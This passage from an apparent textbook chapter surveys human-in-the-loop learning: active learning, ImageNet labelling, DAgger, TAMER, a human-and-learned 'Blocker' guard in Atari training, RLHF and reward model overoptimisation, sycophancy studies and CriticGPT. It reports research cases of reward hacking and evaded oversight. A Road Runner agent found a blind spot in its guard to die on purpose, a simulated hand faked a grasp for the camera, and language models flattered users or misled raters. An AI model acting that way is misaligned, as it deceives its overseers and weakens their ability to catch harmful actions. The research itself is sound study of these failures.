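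Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press and ten categories. For each category they started with three examples and added four labels a round for 249 rounds, which makes 999 labels. They scored each classifier by combining its precision P, the share of the headlines it selected that really belonged, with its recall R, the share of the category's headlines that it found:

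F = 2PR / (P + R)

For the "bonds" category, training on the 999 chosen labels gave an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.51 for training on all 319,463 headlines. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score.

In six of the ten categories, training on a small part of the data worked better than training on all of it. Lewis and Gale concluded that their training procedure made poor use of large samples, probably because it kept too many words as clues. The 500-fold saving therefore partly reflects a weak procedure. In one category, "tickertalk", nothing worked.

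In Lewis and Gale's experiment, the computer took its labels from keywords already attached to the stories instead of asking a person. Some keywords were misleading, and an obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond counted as a story about bonds. The experiment counted labels, but it didn't measure how long a person would take to label one borderline headline after another or how many mistakes they would make. Lewis and Gale also left open how that person would know when to stop, because it is hard to estimate a classifier's accuracy from a sample that isn't random.

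### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The benefit of letting a program choose which examples people label is clearest when the data has no errors. For example, a lender might have 1,000 past borrowers ranked from lowest to highest income. Everyone below some income defaulted and everyone above it repaid, but a clerk has to dig out a file to learn what any one borrower did. The program first requests the 500th borrower's file. If that borrower repaid, the cut-off must be lower, so it requests the 250th file next, and otherwise the 750th. Each file halves the number of places where the cut-off could be, so about ten files are enough, because ten halvings can narrow 1,024 possibilities to one.

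Labelling ten files picked at random would narrow the cut-off to a range of about 170 borrowers on average. The search's advantage over random labelling grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that this kind of search takes about 20 labels where random labelling would take a million.

A single wrong answer can ruin the search. Suppose the true cut-off comes after the 700th borrower, but the clerk misreads the 500th file and reports that the loan was repaid. The program then searches only the lower half, finds only defaulters, and settles on a cut-off just below the 500th. It gets about 200 borrowers wrong, although the other nine answers were correct. If 5% of the clerk's answers are wrong, there is a 40% chance of at least one error in ten. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 7%, but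 only if the clerk's errors are independent, and it wouldn't help if the file itself was wrong.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford explain in *Agnostic Active Learning* (2006) that this problem is hard to avoid because the most informative examples also tend to have the least reliable labels. Real borrowers near a cut-off might default about half the time, and those are the cases the program selects for the clerk to label.

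Noise also sets a mathematical limit on the saving. Let ν be the error rate of the best possible cut-off, and ε how close to that rate the program has to get. Ignoring constants, random labelling in the hardest cases needs at least ν/ε² labels, and active learning needs at least ν²/ε². If the best cut-off gets 10% of borrowers wrong and the program has to come within one percentage point of that rate, the minimums are 1,000 and 100 labels. This tenfold saving is worthwhile, but much smaller than replacing a million labels with 20. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* calls the noiseless setting "seldom relevant for practical applications".

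A program that chooses which examples to have labelled can also end up with a misleading sample of the data, even if every label is right. An example from Dasgupta can be adapted to loans. In order of rising income, 450 borrowers defaulted, 50 repaid, 25 defaulted, 25 repaid and 450 repaid. The first few random labels will probably all come from the two large groups at the ends. The program then guesses a cut-off in the middle, among the two groups of 25, and requests labels only for borrowers near it. It never requests labels for the 50 lower-income borrowers who repaid, so it misclassifies all of them however many labels it gets. A cut-off just below those 50 would make only 25 errors.

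One remedy is to keep every cut-off that is still plausible and ask about any borrower they classify differently, so the program can still ask about the overlooked 50. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct the distortion with weights. For example, if the program had a one-in-ten chance of asking about a borrower, it counts that borrower's label ten times. Both remedies use some labels on examples that a more selective program would skip.

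### ImageNet and the case for volume

Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and their colleagues had people check millions of photographs. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) presented a collection of 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, arranged according to WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. By August 2014 the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall an early estimate of the work. They assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people to check each image, and a speed of two images per second:

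40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds

Labelling the images for ImageNet would have taken one person about 19 years without sleep. The team first planned to use students. They then considered human-in-the-loop methods, but objected that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of its time. They eventually hired about 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

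Their objection also partly applies to uncertainty sampling. Using a 2007 classifier to choose images for labelling would have favoured images that were hard for that classifier. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. It learned from labels that nobody had selected to suit an older method. A collection made for general use can therefore serve methods invented later, though this doesn't show that volume is the cheaper strategy for a single, known task.

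*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet team limited the number of votes it collected to label images. The team searched the web for each category and showed workers the results with a definition, and the workers marked the images that contained the object. People disagree more about Burmese cats than about cats, so a fixed number of votes would be too few for one category or more than necessary for the other. The team therefore had at least ten people vote on a small sample for each category and used the result to work out how far to trust a given set of votes. It then collected votes on each remaining image until it was confident enough. An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

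That figure has a narrow meaning. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search term had already fixed the label, so the workers only had to confirm it. A photograph of a cluttered desk could correctly be labelled "desk", "keyboard" or "mug". A worker checking for mugs would be right to accept it, but couldn't record that the mug was hardly visible behind the keyboard.

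Volume also depended on cheap labour. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports that workers in a repeat of the labelling received $1.50 for looking through 480 images. This comes to $22.50 an hour at two images a second, but about $5.60 an hour at two seconds an image. The researchers rejected a batch if the worker had picked out fewer than a third of its images from the original ImageNet. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* criticises large image collections for making some of this work invisible. People can easily overlook the work when they credit the 2012 breakthrough to the neural network alone.

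### Why a copy drifts away from its teacher

Steering a car, unlike labelling a photograph, changes what the person sees next, and this causes trouble for a program that learns by copying. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of her driving contain very few examples of what to do at the edge. A program trained on them makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, into a situation for which it has few examples.

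Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare how bad this can get with and without corrections. Let ε be the chance that the copy makes a mistake at a given step, in the situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, one mistake takes the copy into unfamiliar territory and it does everything wrong from then on. A mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

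ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2.

Mistakes may also cluster near the start, where they do the most damage, and allowing for this raises the bound to εT².

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the expert teach the program in the situations that the program itself gets into:

1. The expert does the task, and the program learns to copy her.
2. The program does the task, and the computer records every situation it reaches.
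3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program retrains on all the data collected so far, and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the researchers keep whichever version does best in a test. If the rounds are numerous enough, the extra cost of the best version is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most harm that one wrong step can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and u is 5:

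| Steps in the task | Plain copying (εT²) | DAgger (uTε, leaving out the constant) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

Making a task ten times as long raises the bound for ordinary copying a hundredfold and the bound for DAgger tenfold. These are worst cases, and a program that simply copies the expert may do much better. The comparison may also slightly overstate DAgger's advantage, because its ε is the error rate in the situations the program gets into, which may be harder than the expert's. The advantage also depends on u staying small as tasks get longer. If a single mistake sends a car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u can grow with the length of the task and the advantage disappears.

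Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. A program trained only to copy a human expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With an earlier method of theirs, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. At about 1,000 steering decisions a lap and five decisions a second, those 15 laps come to roughly 50 minutes of the expert's time.

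Their other game was Super Mario Bros. The plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped from some distance away, so the copy had never seen what to do right next to one. With DAgger, Mario got stuck during training, received the right correction and learned to get out. The teacher was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It supplied 5,000 answers in each of 20 rounds, which would take a person answering once a second almost 28 hours.

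DAgger also requires an unusual kind of demonstration, in which the expert shows how she would steer a kart that isn't responding to her. Because the program must make mistakes before she can correct them, the method is better suited to a game, where a kart that falls off the track is put back on it, than to a real car.

### Learning what the trainer approves of

Most people can't demonstrate how to fly a model helicopter, but they can tell whether one is flying well. Knox and Stone designed a method called TAMER for tasks like this (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009). The trainer watches the program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove.

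The program uses these key presses to build a model, Ĥ(s, a), of how much the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. After each key press h, it calculates the error

h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the model to make the error smaller. Suppose it expects an approval of 0.2 for dropping a Tetris piece in a certain place, and the trainer disapproves, which counts as −1. The error is −1.2, so the prediction falls, and next time a different placement may come out on top. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because she may have stopped paying attention.

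The simulated frog that went round in circles was trained to maximize its total praise over time. TAMER instead chooses each action by the approval it predicts for that action alone. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so the program doesn't need to calculate them. This works only if the trainer can judge an action soon after seeing it. In a second task, a simulated car took a new action every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to react to each one, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

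Nine people trained the Tetris program. Each had two practice runs, and only the third run counted. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. They compared the result with published programs that had learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
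| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER played Tetris far better than the other programs after three games, but its final results were thousands of times worse. Measuring learning by the number of games also favours TAMER, since a computer can play Tetris all night unattended. The comparison would be fairer where only a limited number of attempts is practical, as with a real robot.

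Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program play any better. Their judgement or the program's simple model may have limited its play, and the experiment can't show which. Knox and Stone proposed using human approval for early learning and the game's own score for fine-tuning. Where no such score exists, the program can't distinguish good actions from ones that only look good to the trainer. The same problem arose when researchers trained language models on predicted approval, using comparisons between outputs instead of key presses.

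### Blocking an action before it happens

A reinforcement learning program tries actions and repeats the ones that score well, so it normally finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. A person's disapproval comes too late if the program has already driven into somebody. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether a person could prevent every disaster during training, including the first.

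In their scheme, the person sees each action before it takes effect. If she considers it catastrophic, she sends a safe action to the game instead and the program receives a penalty. The computer records each situation, the proposed action and whether she blocked it. Researchers then train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate her decisions. Once it does this well enough on examples held back from its training, it replaces her.

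Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose their own definition of a catastrophe for each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. They chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. This ruled out losing a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

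Two of the researchers watched for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, they caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

A penalty alone didn't achieve this. When nobody blocked its actions, the program learned to mostly avoid the forbidden zone in Pong but kept going back. As it got better at staying away, it received the penalty less often and gradually forgot it. Even a program that had mastered the game tried to enter the zone about once every 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A guard therefore has to stay as long as the program is learning, which is a good reason to automate the guarding.

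### How Road Runner got past the guard

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. A program that maximises its score can therefore learn to get killed on purpose. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. That corner looked different from most of the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker failed to prevent these deaths. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

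The program tried many things at random and repeated what scored well. This amounted to a long search for gaps in the guard's training, with no intent to deceive.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one fiftieth of the rate without oversight. That is still about 100 deaths per million frames, which would be unacceptable if the deaths were real. The wrong labels also show that the watchers had made mistakes, even though they had designed the experiment and had every reason to pay attention.

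### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the watcher needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The middle number was low because a beginner at Pong blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the program had learned to avoid it, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the researchers had started with a program that was already this careful, the sum would have been

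0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

without a break, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. A safer program makes its guard more expensive to train.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, they defined the catastrophe as walking off a ledge. A program of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, watching 100 million frames would take about two and a half years.

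The formula also assumes that the watcher stays as alert at the end as at the beginning. In the Pong experiment, she had something to block about every two minutes, close to the rate of signals in Mackworth's clock test. With the careful program, she would wait about 22 hours between catastrophes. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at spotting signals within half an hour, so someone watching for 110 days would probably miss many catastrophes, and the Blocker would learn from each one as an example of a safe action.

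Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the time required. The program could look for catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, or the person could explain why an action is dangerous instead of only blocking it. The person could also take breaks while the program is far from any danger. This last idea resembles uncertainty sampling, since a computer decides when to involve the person, but mistakes have much worse consequences. Lewis and Gale's classifier learned only a little more slowly if it failed to request a label for a headline, whereas a system that fails to call the person when needed lets a catastrophe happen, so it must not miss any.

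### Handing over the decision to intervene

Later work on robots combined these methods. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this work back to DAgger. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, so she controls the robot while correcting it. ThriftyDAgger calls on her when the situation is unfamiliar or risky enough. RLIF treats the moment she steps in as a penalty, so her correction need not be particularly good. HIL-SERL lets her take over during reinforcement learning and stores her corrections with the original demonstrations, so the robot can learn from them again.

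Most of these systems still need a person to keep watching, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks to a second learned program, which also decides when to hand control back and trains alongside the robot. The person's role shifts from teaching the robot to supervising, with the option to take over if both the robot and the second program fail.

This could remove much of the human labour that made blocking impractical, and a guard that keeps learning might close gaps like the one in Road Runner. It might also open new ones, because the robot and its guard would both be changing. The person would have much less to do than the researchers who watched Pong, and would step in only after both the robot and its guard had made a mistake. Bainbridge's objections to leaving an operator to handle rare failures also apply here. A useful test would count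 the harmful actions the guard misses and how many of those the person catches after hours with nothing to correct.

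## Training language models on human preferences, and where raters fail, 2017–2026

A trainer using TAMER had to watch the program the whole time it was learning from her. That was practical for a few games of Tetris, but a neural network may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge a small sample of a program's behaviour, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the rest.

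### Choosing between two clips

Contractors read a short description of a task and watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the better clip, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the program learned by trial and error to earn high scores from this model. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them individually.

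People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, not much more than the $25 cost of computing.

On the robot tasks, the results came close to those of programs trained on the tasks' real scores. The Atari results were mixed. In Q*bert, the program never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the program did better than a similar one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car.

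The method is most useful for tasks that have no score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright after people made 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

### The hand in front of the camera

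OpenAI also describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters honestly reported what they saw. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake, so the researchers instead added thick white lines to the view, which helped people judge depth.

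Another failure came from stopping the comparisons too early. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, a Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal because its clips all showed the program's unskilled early play. DAgger had addressed the same problem in learning from demonstrations, also by continuing to ask a person about the program's current behavior.

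### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which isn't the same as following instructions. When somebody asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story ideas. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

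1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict which of any two responses a contractor would prefer.
3. The model from step 1 responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

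Step 3 involved no human ratings. Ranking used the contractors' time efficiently, because ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model gives every response a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. During training, each choice a rater made adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the chance the reward model gave that choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues had used nearly the same formula but allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, so the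 predicted chance never exceeded 95%, however large the difference.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the response to others. The response may still be incorrect, because raters comparing two wrong responses still choose one.

### The penalty for drifting

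The reward model learned mostly from responses by the model from step 1, so it is less reliable on text that looks very different. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when the model in training moved away from its starting point:

reward = r(response) − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model would write this response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a response that scores 1.2. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 and the response's final score is about 0.9. The average of log(p_new/p_start) over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model has drifted from the starting model.

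Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on internet text.

### What forty contractors achieved

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, who produced training data for InstructGPT and compared its responses with GPT-3's. They preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should only use information from the text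 supplied, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

A model that raters prefer is not necessarily more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

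The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and members of the separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, 72.6% would mean that each contractor picked the better response about 84% of the time. If it came from differences in taste, there would be no single better response. The agreement rate doesn't separate mistakes from differences in taste, and the reward model couldn't separate them either, because most comparisons had a label from only one contractor.

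### Too much of a good score

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce responses that score well without being good. Measuring this with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on most of the 100,000 pairs of responses it labelled. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

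The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n responses and let the reward model pick one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows a curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. The number α describes how fast the responses improve at first, and β (no relation to the β in the drift penalty) how soon the improvement turns into a loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

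| Responses to choose from (n) | Drift (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the experiments, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, so anyone watching only the small model's score would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then also fit the results of a test at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

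Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. For a given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the drift penalty. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgement to measure quality. It is less clear how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied that number but never found a formula for its effect.

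The gold model always preferred the response it scored higher, whereas real raters are inconsistent. The experiment also measured only how far a reward model departs from its rater. Human raters can also be wrong, and more comparisons then train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more closely.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters sometimes mistakenly favour a response because it is agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted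 a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

To test whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

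They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. It scored the persuasive response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

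Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families to narrow down where sycophancy originates. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with later training. That later training includes imitating demonstrations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference ratings. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training abandoned firmly held answers as often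 as loosely held ones.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers measure sycophancy without asking how people perceive it. This criticism is fair for tests of tone, since users may disagree about whether a reply is flattering or encouraging. It is weaker for tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer about arithmetic.

Models can win raters' approval without flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports evidence that training on human preferences can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

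### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a few days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

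The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't report how much each change contributed.

OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well. The company's other behavioural tests also generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

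A few people with time to explore and a clear idea of how the model should behave had noticed a problem that a much larger number of ratings had not revealed. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Whether this works depends on someone being willing to hold back a popular model because of a few people's impressions.

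### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT on the preferences of particular people. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had been admitted from a waiting list that began with employees' contacts. People affected by the model who were neither customers nor contractors had no say.

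Even with a representative group of raters, the method turns a majority preference into a rule. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a formal reply and 27% a chatty one. The reward model will score the formal reply one point higher, and a language model that maximises its score will write formally to everybody. The drift penalty barely weakens this effect. With β at 0.1, the model that best balances score against penalty still multiplies the odds of the formal reply by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000.

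A user who dislikes a model's tone can ask for a different one, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI planned to offer a choice of personalities. Differing preferences are harder to accommodate when the model's response affects other people. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text would affect that group disproportionately. They also suggested models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but acknowledged that someone would still have to choose the groups.

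### Better instructions and better critics

Telling raters more precisely what to reward can improve their ratings. In one of the early robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, and these comparisons trained the robot better than comparisons computed from the real score. Instructions can also have too strong an effect, as may have happened when OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward humility. This may be why the model wrote that there was no way to predict accurately what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

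Instructions to the reward model can also help. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model chose less sycophantic responses, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge would on the misconceptions they tested.

Instructions don't help a rater who can't see what is wrong with a response. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

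For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed programs without help. They spent about 50 minutes on each program but still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the models' critiques also included trivial objections and bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they were unlikely to report bugs that CriticGPT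 had missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to programming. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the response deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" responses this much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only responses in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in half of the responses, for example, second raters would have substantially marked down 12% of the total. Some second raters may also have believed the critiques too readily, an error known as automation bias.

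The critiques were meant to help train better models, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether they did, because running the whole training process with and without them would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, and noted that this could fail if critics introduce consistent biases.

### What people rate in 2026

By 2026, laboratories used automatic checks and AI judges for much of the scoring, but they were also hiring lawyers, doctors and other professionals in large numbers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. Chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has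 no such ready-made test, so the companies pay professionals to write the tests.

Katya, a content marketer in that feature, worked on a project where several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria that an answer should meet. One task took several hours. Such a list can be used to grade any number of answers, so the professional's judgement applies more widely than a choice between two responses would. But if a lawyer forgets to require that the cases cited in an answer exist, every answer graded with her list can cite invented cases without losing marks.

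People also still rate conversations directly. Katya's next project was to assess chats for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the chats were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Exame's *Trabalhadores substituídos pela IA estão sendo recontratados para treiná-la* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes specialists judging which answers are more useful and pointing out factual errors and prejudice. In mathematics, contractors correct the model's reasoning. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe interviewed a student who had to find the first wrong line in a model's solution, replace it and let the model continue, usually three or four times before the solution was right.

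### Pay and pressure

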